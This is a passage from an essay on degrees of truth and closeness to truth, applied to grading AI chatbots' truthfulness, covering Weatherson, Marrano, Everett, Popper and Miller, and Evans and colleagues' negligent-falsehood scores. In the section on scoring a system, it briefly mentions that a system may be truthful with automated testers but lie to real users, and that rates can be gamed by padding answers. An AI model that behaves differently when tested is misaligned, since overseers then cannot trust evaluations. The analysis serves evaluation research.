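Weatherson also argues that a complete ranking draws too sharp a line around the borderline cases. In such a ranking, "Alan is tall" is either less true than "0 = 0" or equally true, and an "or" statement is exactly as true as the truer of its halves. So if the "or" statement about Alan is definitely true, one of its halves is definitely true, and Alan is either definitely a borderline case or definitely not one. Yet it is often unclear whether someone is a borderline case. Without a complete ranking, "Alan is a borderline case" can itself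 lie between true and false. Smith's set of acceptable assignments faced the same difficulty about its boundary, but Weatherson's solution is neater here because he only has to apply "truer" a second time.

### From comparisons to numbers

Marrano (2016), in *Truth from comparison*, also starts from comparisons, but she wants to recover the numbers. Her model is the history of utility in economics. Economists once tried to measure how much pleasure a good gives. Pareto argued in 1906 that they only needed to know which of two pleasures was larger, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later proved which patterns of preference can be represented by numbers. Marrano thinks degrees of truth can measure the relation "more or less true than" in the same way. On this account, a degree of 0.7 records a statement's position among all the others.

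Her basic conditions on the relation "no more true than" are modest. Every statement must be no more true than itself, and if A is no more true than B, and B is no more true than C, then A must be no more true than C. The relation doesn't have to rank every pair of statements. Replacing part of a compound statement with an equally true part must leave the compound equally true. To fit the chosen logic, every theorem must be absolutely true, and "if A then B" must be absolutely true exactly when A is no more true than B.

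Marrano proves that, in Łukasiewicz logic, any such order that puts absolute falsity below absolute truth has at least one matching assignment of degrees from 0 to 1. The assignment follows Łukasiewicz's rules, and whenever A is no more true than B, A's degree is no higher than B's.

The theorem only goes from the order to the numbers. Suppose that "Bob is tall" is truer than "Alan is tall", and that neither is ranked against "the coat is red". Scores of 0.6 for Bob's statement, 0.4 for Alan's and 0.9 for the coat's fit this order. They still fit if the coat's score is changed to 0.1, or if Bob's and Alan's are both changed to 0.5. So one statement can have a higher score than another without being truer, and two statements can have equal scores even though one is truer.

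Stronger conditions tie the numbers and the order more closely together, as the results in Marrano's thesis show.

| Logic and order | Numbers that fit | Can one read the order off the numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz, some pairs unranked | at least one assignment, in general several | no |
| Łukasiewicz, every pair ranked | exactly one assignment | only where the numbers differ |
| Łukasiewicz, every pair ranked and no infinitely small degrees | exactly one assignment | yes |
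| Gödel, every pair ranked | any stretching that keeps the order and leaves 0 and 1 fixed | yes |
| Classical | only 0 and 1 | no, if some statements lie in between |

Gödel logic is another logic with degrees from 0 to 1. In it, "if A then B" has degree 1 when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise has the same degree as B. This rule involves no addition or subtraction, so only the order of the degrees matters. A degree of 0.6 could be replaced by 0.9 as long as the order stayed the same.

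In Łukasiewicz logic, ranking statements by how true they are can determine the exact degree of truth of each one, because the ranking includes compound statements, such as those formed with the strong "or", which adds degrees. Suppose that joining two copies of "Alan is tall" with this "or" gives a statement that is not absolutely true, but joining three copies gives one that is. Then the degree of "Alan is tall" is at least a third and less than a half, and comparisons with longer compounds narrow the range further.

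A complete order of this kind is therefore as precise as the numbers. Marrano accepts that, without infinitely small degrees, the order and the numbers are formulations of the same mathematical object. She gives priority to the comparisons because they don't require mysterious objects called degrees of truth. This answers the question of what 0.7 is supposed to be, but it doesn't explain why a coat should be red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. That question becomes what makes one very long compound statement truer than another. She responds by leaving some pairs of statements unranked, which means that no single assignment of numbers is correct.

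The classical case applies to Weatherson because his order obeys classical logic. Marrano's theorem allows such an order only zeros and ones, so every statement between true and false gets a zero or a one, which erases the differences his theory describes. His order can have intermediate numbers if the degree of a compound statement isn't calculated from the degrees of its parts. For example, a statement's degree could be the share of precise readings on which it is true. This share preserves every ranking he recognises, but it also ranks the pairs he leaves unranked, and giving some readings more weight than others can reverse those extra rankings.

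### Unrelated claims

Weatherson orders statements by logical strength. A is at least as true as B when it is definitely the case that if B holds, A does too. So "Lagos is expensive or noisy" is at least as true as "Lagos is expensive". If we know that Bob is taller than Alan, "Bob is tall" is truer than "Alan is tall", because any standard that makes Alan tall also makes Bob tall. These rankings are hard to dispute, but comparing unrelated claims is more problematic.

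Elizabeth Harman put such a case to him. Suppose that France barely qualifies as a borderline case of a hexagon, and that George Washington falls just short of being definitely honest. "Washington is honest" then seems truer than "France is hexagonal", but the theory doesn't rank it as truer. Suppose, for example, that France is hexagonal on one in ten precise readings of "hexagonal", and Washington is honest on nine in ten precise readings of "honest". Of the 100 combinations of readings, the claim about Washington is true on 90 and the claim about France on 10. But on one combination France is hexagonal and Washington isn't honest, and that is enough to leave the two claims unranked.

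Jonathan Schaffer's case uses a single word, "genius". One person is a borderline genius, about midway between clear cases and clear non-cases, and another is very nearly a clear genius. "The first is a genius" seems at least as true as "the second is not a genius", but on Weatherson's theory it isn't. Cian Dorr pointed out that the theory also rules out inferring "A is truer than B" from "A is true and B is false". Combined with the constraints, that inference would leave no statements between true and false. Weatherson allows a weaker version, on which A is truer than B if A is definitely true and B is definitely false. He adds that probably we can only call A true and B false when A is definitely true and B is definitely false.

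He replies to all three that their intuitions depend on assuming that "truer" ranks every pair, and lose their appeal without that assumption. People are tempted to assume the same about "more intelligent than", he says, and a whole industry produces numbers for intelligence as a result.

The reply applies to Dorr's example because that example requires every pair of claims to have a ranking. Dorr and colleagues assume that anything at least as tall as a tall thing is also tall. By the same reasoning, if A is true and B isn't, B can't be at least as true as A, so A must be truer if every pair has a ranking. Harman's example doesn't require a complete ranking. Someone can believe that the reddish coat and the man of middling height have no ranking and still be confident about Washington and France. This only requires some rankings between unrelated claims, and Weatherson gives no separate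 reason to reject those.

Marrano's framework does permit comparisons across different properties. She says one statement can be truer than another because one thing is redder than another is tall. But with Łukasiewicz logic, contradictions can again be half true, and "if France is hexagonal, Washington is honest" becomes absolutely true. She answers that classical logic already has odd "if" statements like this one, and that an order can leave unrelated claims unranked. The first answer is fair, but the second again gives up Harman's ranking. Marrano also quotes Weatherson's remark that intuitions about "truer" don't fit well with intuitions about when such "if" statements are definitely true. This is a damaging admission by Weatherson, because the link between "truer" and "if" is one of his own constraints.

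People who rank the claims about Washington and France seem to be comparing how close each comes to a clear case. Logical strength doesn't measure that, or closeness to the truth. The claims that there are nine planets and that there are nine billion are both precise and false, so they are equally true on Weatherson's order. The claim that the number of planets is zero or more is at the very top. For a chatbot that mostly states names, dates and quantities, his order only separates true claims from false ones.

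### What an order alone permits

An order lets a grader rank some claims against each other and sometimes pick out the worst one. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains the claims that Bob is tall, that Alan is tall and that the coat is red. The claim about Bob ranks above the one about Alan, but the answer has no single worst claim, because the claims about Alan and the coat can't be ranked against each other. If the chatbot adds that there are nine planets, that claim is the worst because it is absolutely false. But if several claims are absolutely false, they all tie for worst, however harmless or wild they are. A grader can compare two chatbots by their worst claims only if those two claims can be ranked against each other.

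It would help graders if comparing claims were easier than scoring them. Marrano knows of some experimental evidence that comparing is easier for probabilities, but of none for truth.

A grader can't tell from an order alone which claims are nearly true, because nearness is a matter of distance. Weatherson concedes that he can't define "almost true", so he can't explain the appeal of the sorites paradox as the numerical theory does. He adopts Kit Fine's suggestion that people hear "tall" as "definitely tall". In a row of men of decreasing height, "it is not the case that this man is tall and the next man isn't" then sounds right, because no definitely tall man stands next to one who is definitely not tall. The suggestion also explains why "either this man isn't tall or the next man is" sounds much less convincing, although the two sentences are logically equivalent. Marrano gets a little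 more from the order. She can say that "if this man is tall, the next one is" is at least as true as the same sentence about a man further along, but she can't say that either sentence is close to absolute truth.

Averaging truthfulness scores also requires knowing how far apart they are. An order alone can't settle whether two claims from the middle are better than one from the top and one from the bottom, just as it can't settle which number to assign to "half-true".

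"Twice as truthful" requires more than a ranking. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 represent the fact that one claim is truer than another just as well as scores of 0.8 and 0.4 do. Łukasiewicz logic does give "twice as true" a meaning for single statements that fall short of absolute truth. B is twice as true as A if it is exactly as true as two copies of A joined by the strong "or". This meaning depends on the strong "or" adding degrees of truth, and nobody has shown that the ordinary "or" does this.

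## The view that truth has no degrees and "more true" means something else

Anyone who thinks truth has no degrees has to explain what people mean when they call a remark "very true" or truer than another. On this view, every claim is either true or false once its meaning is settled, and what varies by degree may be how blue the sky is, how many readings of a sentence are true, or how far a false figure is from the right one.

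### How English speakers use "true"

Jared Henderson argued in 2021 that "true" is a gradable adjective, one that allows "more" and "very", and that truth itself comes in degrees. Linguists usually divide adjectives into three classes. "Tall" is relative, because what counts as tall depends on the context, and nobody can be completely tall. "Full" is absolute, because its scale has an end and a glass can be completely full. "Prime" has no scale, so a number can't be partly prime. Égré (2021), in *Half-Truths and the Liar*, reports that Henderson puts "true" and "false" at opposite ends of a closed scale, like "full" and "empty". Égré largely agrees, noting that "partly true" and "true to some extent" are ordinary English, whereas "pregnant to some extent" sounds wrong.

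Susan Haack had rejected this classification in 1980. She noted that people say "extremely flat" but don't normally say "extremely true". She added that calling a road very flat suggests that it isn't perfectly flat, while calling a remark very true need not suggest that it isn't perfectly true. Égré replies that "completely" is a better test than "extremely", which also goes with "tall", and that "very" carries the same weak suggestion with both "flat" and "true". Haack seems to be right about ordinary conversation, where someone who answers "very true" is usually agreeing with emphasis.

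Speakers also use degree words with adjectives that have no scale. "Very pregnant" means far along or visibly pregnant, and the phrase doesn't show that pregnancy comes in degrees. Égré thinks "true" is different, since "not completely true" sounds natural and "not completely pregnant" doesn't. But he admits that "hexagonal" is a harder case, because one can call a figure "not completely hexagonal". He also admits that the line between absolute adjectives and those without a scale is thin. The grammatical evidence therefore favours Henderson but doesn't settle the question.

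In *True Gradability* (2021), Poppy Mankowitz examines what would follow if he were right. Mankowitz notes that the standard analysis of "more true" would rely on degrees of truth, which most theories of truth have difficulty accommodating. One such theory is deflationism, on which "true" has only a logical function. On this view, "Dogs are mammals" is true if and only if dogs are mammals, and there is nothing more to say about its truth. Being a mammal doesn't seem to come in degrees, so it is unclear what a degree of truth would measure.

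Her later paper *Not Half True* (2023) argues against inferring degrees of truth from phrases such as "very true". It cites Marcin Morzycki's 2011 analysis of "more dumb than crazy". On his account, the phrase compares how loosely the two words fit, with "dumb" fitting better, rather than amounts of dumbness and craziness. Some uses of "more true" may work the same way. Égré quotes the preacher F. W. Robertson, who thought it "more true to say" that our opinions depend on our lives than that our lives depend on our opinions. Robertson may have meant that the first sentence was a better way to put it, or, as Égré suggests, that opinions depend on lives to a greater extent than the reverse. On the second reading, dependence comes in degrees, and someone who believes that statements are simply true or false can accept that.

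Égré defines a half-truth as a sentence that is true in one sense and not in another. In the Bible, Abraham tells King Abimelech that Sarah is his sister. She is his father's daughter but not his mother's, so the statement is true if "sister" includes half-sisters and false if it doesn't. In another example, a customer complains that a wardrobe organiser advertised as 27 inches tall is taller with its compulsory attachments on top. Égré concludes that "true" has two meanings, a strict one (true in every relevant sense) and a tolerant one (true in at least one).

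However, the two senses in these examples belong to "sister" and "27 inches tall", not to "true". Égré says that truth within a single sense is a "yes-or-no matter". A fact-checker who accepts this can ask which sense the speaker meant, or which one the audience would understand, and then mark the claim true or false. If she prefers to leave it as a half-truth, she shouldn't assume that it deserves 0.5, because, as Égré remarks, a half-truth need not be true in exactly half of its senses, and one relevant sense in which it is true can sometimes outweigh several in which it isn't.

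Mankowitz (2024), in *One "True" Meaning*, finds no clear evidence that "true" has several meanings. One test for ambiguity is whether a speaker can affirm and deny the same thing in one context without contradiction. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" passes if the speaker is pointing at a riverbank. "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" seems to fail. Mankowitz mainly discusses matters of taste and paradoxical sentences, so her results bear only indirectly on Abraham's statement that Sarah is his sister. "'Sarah is my sister' is true, but it is also not true" sounds consistent, but a listener can make sense of it by switching between two senses of "sister", so it isn't evidence that "true" has several meanings.

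Surveys of ordinary speakers haven't resolved the question either. Mankowitz describes a 2022 study by Reuter and Brun in which Jill tells Robert she will go to a party, then changes her plans. Robert, relying on what she told him, says that she is at the party. Asked whether his answer was true or false, 59.6 per cent of participants chose "true". Reuter and Brun suggest that "true" might be ambiguous between fitting the facts and fitting the speaker's other beliefs. Mankowitz objects that the result didn't differ significantly from 50 per cent, and that confusion about the task could explain it. Either explanation is a problem for truthfulness scores, because some human raters may give credit for a reasonable mistake if their instructions don't explain what "true" means.

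### Everett's logic of amounts

Everett (2000), in *A Simple Logic for Comparisons and Vagueness*, explains comparisons while keeping sentences simply true or false. In his logic, each simple sentence gets an amount from 0 to 1 for how much a thing has a property. Each predicate, such as "sincere", also gets a standard, the lowest amount at which it applies. The sentence is true if the amount meets the standard and false otherwise. A comparison such as "Frank is more sincere than Suzanne" depends only on the two amounts.

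Suppose Frank's sincerity is 0.9 and Suzanne's is 0.7. Everett sets the standard at 0.75. The other rows show the results of his rule with a lower and a higher standard.

| Standard for "sincere" | "Frank is sincere" | "Suzanne is sincere" | "Frank is more sincere than Suzanne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | true | true | true |
| 0.75 | true | false | true |
| 0.95 | false | false | true |

On this view, "and", "or" and "not" operate only on truth and falsity, so "he is awake and he is not awake" is always false, and Williamson's objection to the numerical theory doesn't apply. Everett writes that he can't make intuitive sense of assigning degrees to compound sentences of this kind. In his explanation, calling "the sky is blue" very true means saying that the sky is very blue, just as calling it true in California means saying that the sky is blue in California.

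Everett argues that people can agree on the amount and disagree about the truth. This is his answer to degree theorists who might say that his amounts are degrees of truth under another name. Two people with different standards may agree that tonight's moon is full to degree 0.9, yet only one of them calls it full. Fuzzy logic can't account for this disagreement, he argues, because it needs one cut-off for every predicate, at which a sentence becomes true enough to reason with. Smith's definition of a valid argument, for example, uses 0.5 throughout. Everett lets each predicate have its own standard and lets speakers differ over it.

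The sorites paradox shows a drawback of this view. Under any fixed standard for "bald", a single hair separates the bald from the rest. Everett says this boundary is a speaker's decision, which might change tomorrow, rather than a fact about heads. He concludes that "he is bald" doesn't express a complete proposition, and that a scientific description of the world should use only comparisons and measurements instead of such sentences. That is a lot to give up, since much of ordinary speech consists of them.

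This drawback is less serious for a fact-checker. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug's side effect is rare, and the records show that it affects one patient in 2,000. The fact-checker can choose a standard for "rare", perhaps the one that doctors use, and mark the claim true or false. She can also report the frequency, so that readers with a different standard can judge the claim themselves. A score of 0.7 would leave out both the standard and the frequency.

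Amounts of different properties are hard to compare. Everett puts them all on one scale from 0 to 1 and concedes that this is artificial. "Sally is taller than Jack is wide around" may be true on that scale but false in feet. An average of Frank's sincerity and a coat's redness would likewise depend on the choice of scale.

Everett's logic is also little help in ranking precise claims. It makes "there are nine planets" and "there are nine billion planets" equally false, so ranking them requires a measure of closeness to truth instead.

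### Popper's definition and why it failed

Philosophers of science needed a notion of closeness to truth because successful theories often turn out to be false. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Karl Popper, who wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is not true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. This comparison doesn't require degrees of truth, because both theories can be simply false.

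Popper defines closeness to the truth by comparing the consequences of theories. A true theory has only true consequences, while a false one has both true and false consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and A also has a true consequence that B lacks or avoids a false one that B has.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. For example, adding the truth that Earth has one moon to the false theory that there are nine planets gives the theory a new true consequence. But it also gives the theory a new false consequence, "there are nine planets and Earth has one moon", which didn't follow from the original theory.

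Removing one falsehood from a theory that contains others doesn't make it rank higher. For example, a theory might say that there are nine planets and that Earth has two moons. It implies that either there aren't nine planets or Earth has two moons, which is true because there are eight planets. Without the claim about the moons, the theory no longer implies this "or" statement, so it has lost a true consequence along with the false one. The same two constructions rule out ranking any false theory above another.

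According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper was tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone. On that measure, adding any claim that doesn't already follow from a false theory brings the theory closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" counts as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it implies every truth the shorter theory does and more. If a company scored its chatbot this way, the chatbot could raise the score of a false answer by adding nonsense to it.

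Other philosophers kept Popper's idea but counted only relevant consequences. Schurz and Weingartner's version (2010) avoids artificial combinations such as the one about planets and moons. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, their method ranks "it is hot and dry" first, "it is dry" second and "it is cold and dry" third, as one would hope. The method needs a rule for which consequences are relevant, much as an evaluator needs a rule for splitting a chatbot's answer into claims. It also never ranks a false statement as closer to the truth than a true one, even when the true one is empty, such as "it is raining or it isn't".

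### Distance from the actual facts

In the 1970s, Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead compared the situations a claim allows with the actual situation, as in the earlier toy example that counted wrong weather traits. If it is hot, rainy and windy, their approach ranks "cold, rainy and windy" closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", which Popper's definition couldn't do.

For incomplete descriptions, instead of averaging or summing the distances, Hilpinen compares the nearest and the farthest situation that each claim allows. One claim is closer to the truth than another if its nearest and farthest situations are both at least as close to the actual one, and at least one of them is closer. This leaves some pairs unranked. Again, no false claim can be closer to the truth than a true one, so Newton's theory, which is false, ranks no closer than "it is raining or it isn't".

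Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that ranks every pair of claims. It averages two numbers, the distance of the nearest situation and the sum of all the distances. The table shows how two false claims score on this measure and on the direct average of the distances, again in hot, rainy and windy weather.

| Claim | Errors in the situations it allows | Direct average | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
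| It is cold and dry | 2 or 3 | 2.5 | (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 |
| It is cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 |

Lower numbers are better, so the two measures disagree. Niiniluoto's measure implausibly counts a forecast that has two traits wrong as closer to the truth if it also gets the third wrong, because the forecast becomes more specific. But the direct average also awkwardly gives "It is hot or dry", which is true and rules out some kinds of weather, an average distance of 1.5, the same as "it is hot or it isn't", which rules out nothing.

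According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz and Weingartner complain that there seems to be no objective way to choose between such measures. General principles could narrow the choice to one measure, but nobody has found a set that is generally accepted. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by scoring only complete answers to a fixed list of questions, since each answer then allows just one situation.

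### Miller's weather example

Miller's main objection applies even to complete descriptions. Counting errors requires a list of traits, and a different list can reverse the ranking. He calls the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

In the table, theory A is wrong only about the heat, and theory B is wrong about all three original traits.

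| | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Each row describes the same weather once in each vocabulary. If it is cold and Minnesotan, it must be dry, and if it is cold and Arizonan, it must be still. Both theories are false in both vocabularies, but A is closer to the truth in the first and B is closer in the second.

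Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either list of words, because each can be defined from the other in the same way. Someone who grew up with the new words could call "rainy" an artificial combination of "hot" and "Minnesotan", just as we might call "Minnesotan" an artificial combination of "hot" and "rainy". For that person, "rainy" means "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" means "hot if and only if Arizonan".

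The problem also arises with ordinary words. Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million, costs of $80 million and a profit of $20 million, and two chatbots report on its finances for the year.

| | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| First chatbot | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Second chatbot | 110 | 90 | 20 |

Any two of these figures determine the third, so a complete report needs only two. If a grader checks revenue and costs, the first chatbot has one error and the second has two. If the grader checks costs and profit, the first has two errors and the second has one. The ranking also reverses if the grader adds up the sizes of the errors. The first chatbot is off by 10 million and the second by 20 million on revenue and costs, but the first is off by 20 million and the second by 10 million on costs and profit. Checking all three figures produces a tie, but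 it counts some mistakes twice, since a wrong cost figure with the right revenue guarantees a wrong profit. All three figures are ordinary accounting terms, and an accountant could defend checking any of these lists.

### Two replies and what they cost

One reply is that only some words pick out genuine properties. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" do, while "Minnesotan" describes an artificial combination. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science has to discover which properties are genuine. If this reply is right, Miller's second list is the wrong one for measuring closeness to the truth.

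This reply makes closeness to the truth harder to estimate. Suppose we know only that it is rainy, and we compare "cold, rainy and windy" with "cold, dry and windy". If the ordinary list is right, the first must be closer to the truth, because the two differ only about the rain. If Miller's list might be right, we can't be sure. When the weather is hot, rainy and windy, for example, the first claim has three errors on his list and the second has two. So we would need evidence about which properties are genuine as well as about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such evidence could exist, for example if genuine properties are the ones that enter into causal relations, and that one could then weight each list by its probability.

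The reply is also weak as a basis for scoring chatbots, because most of what they are asked about is more like company finances than physics. We may learn from physics that electric charge is a more genuine property than being Minnesotan, but we can't learn from it whether a company's costs are more genuine than its profit.

Tichý replied in 1978 that the two vocabularies don't express the same claims. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one trait, but their supposed translations differ in all three and so aren't neighbours. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, at least one of the translations must be wrong. In that case, Miller's table compares different claims, which can be ranked differently without contradiction.

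Tichý's reply keeps a measure of closeness independent of vocabulary, but it has the serious drawback that people with different vocabularies can no longer compare their successes. Two teams of forecasters could observe the same weather and make what look like equivalent predictions, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The same difficulty arises in classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities. In the company example, the reply would mean that a report of revenue and costs makes a different claim from a report of revenue and profit, even though anyone can work out either from the other by subtraction.

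A more modest option is to choose which quantities to compare based on the question. If an investor asks about revenue and costs, a grader can measure errors in those two figures and call the first chatbot closer on that question. This gives up the idea that one answer is closer to the truth in itself, but a company choosing a chatbot for investors may not need it. The grader has to choose the quantities before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the grader could pick the ones that favour a preferred chatbot.

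### What a score has to specify

If truth has no degrees, a score of 0.7 for a single claim is incomplete until its maker says what it measures. For "the side effect is rare", the maker could report how often the side effect occurs and the standard for "rare". For Abraham's statement, the maker could report which senses of "sister" make it true and how much weight each sense gets. For a false number, the maker could report its distance from the correct one. These quantities have different units, and scaling them all to between 0 and 1 doesn't make them comparable.

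Measuring distance from the truth also requires a list of traits and a way to measure each one. Even a single number can be measured in more than one way. The solar system has eight planets. If one chatbot says four and another says thirteen, four is closer by subtraction, because it is off by four and thirteen is off by five. But thirteen is closer by ratio, because it is off by a factor of about 1.6 and four is off by a factor of two. Someone who says that the first chatbot came closer to the truth therefore has to specify that they are measuring by subtraction.

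Some rankings do not depend on these choices. Suppose a third chatbot reports revenue of 100 million dollars, costs of 85 million and a profit of 15 million. Its revenue figure is as accurate as the first chatbot's, and its other two figures are closer to the truth both by subtraction and by ratio, so it ranks above the first chatbot whichever two of the three figures the grader checks. Its ranking against the second chatbot does depend on which two figures the grader checks. By subtraction, the third chatbot is closer on revenue and costs, with a total error of 5 million compared with 20 million, but the two tie at 10 million on costs and profit.

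## Proposals to grade AI statements and weight severe falsehoods

Evans and colleagues proposed a single accuracy score, between 0 and 1, for statements of every kind, from birth years to vague predictions. For a clear claim, the score can be the probability that the claim is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it represents "a fuzzier notion of accuracy". They use the same example when discussing how close a statement is to the truth, so they probably meant closeness, though a degree of truth would also fit.

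### Scoring a statement

The scores are meant to identify negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that present-day AI systems should have been able to recognise as such. Each statement gets two scores. One comes from evaluators who have all the known information, including anything that came to light later. The other comes from benchmark AI systems trained to approximate the evaluators' scores. A statement is negligent if both scores are below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a claim that gets 0.1 from the evaluators and 0.9 from the benchmark systems is an excusable mistake, because even systems trained to spot falsehoods would have missed it. The same claim would be negligent if the benchmark systems gave it 0.2.

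This test needs only a ranking of the statements and a threshold. Squaring every score and the threshold would not change which statements fall above the threshold.

Evans and colleagues also describe a test without scores, in which evaluators compare a statement with what other AI systems would say in a similar situation. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales chatbots would have said something significantly more truthful about the hats or admitted that they didn't know. They concede that comparing may be easier than scoring, because truthfulness is so complicated to judge. But if every hat-selling chatbot exaggerates in the same way, the test won't find any of them negligent. Comparisons also can't be averaged, so the later steps of their scheme still require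 scores.

Some statements have more than one reading. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evaluators score each reading, weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way, and add up the results. If nine listeners in ten think of height, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. This specifies where the weights for a half-truth come from, which Égré did not do in his account. However, a score of 0.9 here means that a tenth of the audience comes away with a false belief, whereas a score of 0.9 for a weather forecast means that the whole audience comes away with the same belief, which will probably turn out to be true.

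If a statement makes several claims, such as "It will rain in New York and stay dry in San Francisco," evaluators split it and check each claim in the context of the others.

### Scoring a system

To grade a whole system, evaluators can count its negligent falsehoods per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. The choice affects developers' incentives. If a chatbot makes five negligent falsehoods in 100 claims, adding 100 obvious truths halves its rate per claim without correcting anything. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several such measures to make scores harder to manipulate.

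Detecting rare falsehoods also requires large tests. If one answer in 1,000 contains a negligent falsehood, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 37 per cent chance of finding none, and a test of 3,000 still has a 5 per cent chance. Since people can't check that many answers by hand, the paper expects grading to be at least partly automated. It also warns that a system may be truthful with automated testers and lie to real users.

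The worst-case measure is based on the most severe falsehood that anyone can get a system to state, perhaps the one with the lowest accuracy score. According to the paper, it may be infeasible to require that a system never state a negligent falsehood, because systems like today's behave erratically on some inputs. The paper suggests a weaker requirement, that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. Evaluators can apply this requirement without a scale because a system either meets it or doesn't.

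Averages have the opposite fault of being too lenient on the worst statements. A claim's shortfall is 1 minus its accuracy score. Ten claims with a score of 0.5 have a total shortfall of 5, while one outright lie has a shortfall of only 1, so a developer who wants a better average should work on the half-truths first. Evans and colleagues think severe falsehoods do much of the harm and that penalties should rise sharply with severity. They therefore suggest replacing the shortfall with

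(1 − accuracy)^a

where a is the severity exponent. An obvious falsehood costs 1 and a clear truth costs 0 whatever the exponent, but a larger exponent makes everything in between cheaper. The paper doesn't give a value for a.

### Counting microlies

A draft protocol for "counting microlies", left out of the published paper, used an exponent of 4 to give severe falsehoods more weight. The reason given in an online discussion of the paper was that one definitely false statement seems much worse than four statements that are each "only 75% true". Without an exponent, the one false statement would get the same penalty as the other four combined.

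| Exponent | One definite falsehood | Four statements at 0.75 | Number of statements at 0.75 that cost as much as one definite falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.016 | 256 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.00006 | 65,536 |

The number 4 was a best guess based on how bad a few examples seemed. That is a reasonable way to start, but the table shows how much the choice matters. Someone who finds 16 such statements about as bad as one definite falsehood should choose 2, and probably few people have a firm opinion on whether the right number is 16 or 256.

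The exponent is also hard to separate from the scores. Suppose one evaluator gives a slightly inaccurate claim 0.75 and uses an exponent of 4, while another gives it 0.996 and uses no exponent. Both give the claim a penalty of about 0.004. If only the order of the scores means anything, no exponent is the right one, because stretching the scale can undo any exponent. Probabilities can't be stretched this way, so the choice of exponent makes a real difference for them, but it is also hardest to defend there.

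### What "75% true" has to mean

Suppose a chatbot states flatly that it will rain tomorrow in four cities, and an evaluator with the best available forecasts thinks each claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. By tomorrow night, each will have turned out simply true or simply false. A false claim then has an accuracy of 0 and costs 1, and a true one costs nothing. The expected cost is

4 × (0.25 × 1^a + 0.75 × 0^a) = 1

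for every exponent above 0, because raising 1 or 0 to such a power doesn't change it. On average, the four claims contain one falsehood, whether or not the weather in one city is related to the weather in another.

An evaluator who grades the same claims today with an exponent of 4 gives a penalty of 0.016, which is 64 times smaller. With this exponent, 256 unhedged claims that each have a 75 per cent probability of being true receive the same total penalty as one definite falsehood, even though 64 of them are false on average.

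With any exponent above 1, an evaluator who learns more will on average penalize the same claims more heavily. Chatbots would therefore get lower penalties for guessing about matters that nobody can check yet than for guessing equally well about matters that somebody can check. Only an exponent of 1 gives the same expected penalty before and after the evaluator learns the facts.

The same problem arises with ambiguous statements. If an evaluator first combines the scores for the two readings of the Everest claim, she gets a score of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1^4, or 0.0001. If she applies the exponent to each reading and then combines the penalties, the penalty is 0.1, which is the share of listeners who end up with a false belief.

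So the lower penalty for "75% true" statements needs some justification other than their probability. One is that the statements are vague and 0.75 is their degree of truth. "The film is long" won't later turn out to be simply true or false, so four such statements may include no outright falsehood. But the exponent magnifies any imprecision in the degrees. Four statements at 0.70 receive a total penalty of 0.032, twice that of four at 0.75. If acceptable degrees for a half-true statement run from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the earlier example of Smith's theory, its penalty runs from 0.026 to 0.13, a fivefold range.

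Closeness to truth offers a better justification. Suppose one chatbot gets four train times wrong by five minutes each, and another gets three exactly right and one wrong by twenty minutes. The total error is the same, but a traveller who always arrives ten minutes early could miss a train only with the second chatbot. A severity exponent above 1 suits her because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. Someone adding up minutes of delay for a compensation claim needs an exponent of 1, because the four small errors are as bad as the one large one. The two users can agree on how far each answer was from the truth and still need different exponents.

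A third possibility is that the penalty measures blame for overconfidence. If a chatbot flatly asserts two claims that turn out false, its developer is more to blame for the one that the evidence plainly contradicted than for the one that was probably true given the evidence. This reading fits the scheme best, because Evans and colleagues want to penalise negligence, and they say a statement shouldn't generally count as negligent if it was reasonable given the information available at the time.

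But a total of this kind no longer measures how true the chatbot's output is, and two chatbots with equally many false claims can have very different totals. It also can't depend on probability alone. If the chance of rain is 75 per cent, "it will probably rain" deserves no blame, but "it will certainly rain" deserves some. Evans and colleagues account for this by telling evaluators to consider how much confidence a statement expresses. They also distinguish a claim about probability from an unconfident claim. Someone who says that, after considering all the evidence, God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist is stating a middling probability with great confidence. A single accuracy score for the claim that God exists would not capture this distinction.

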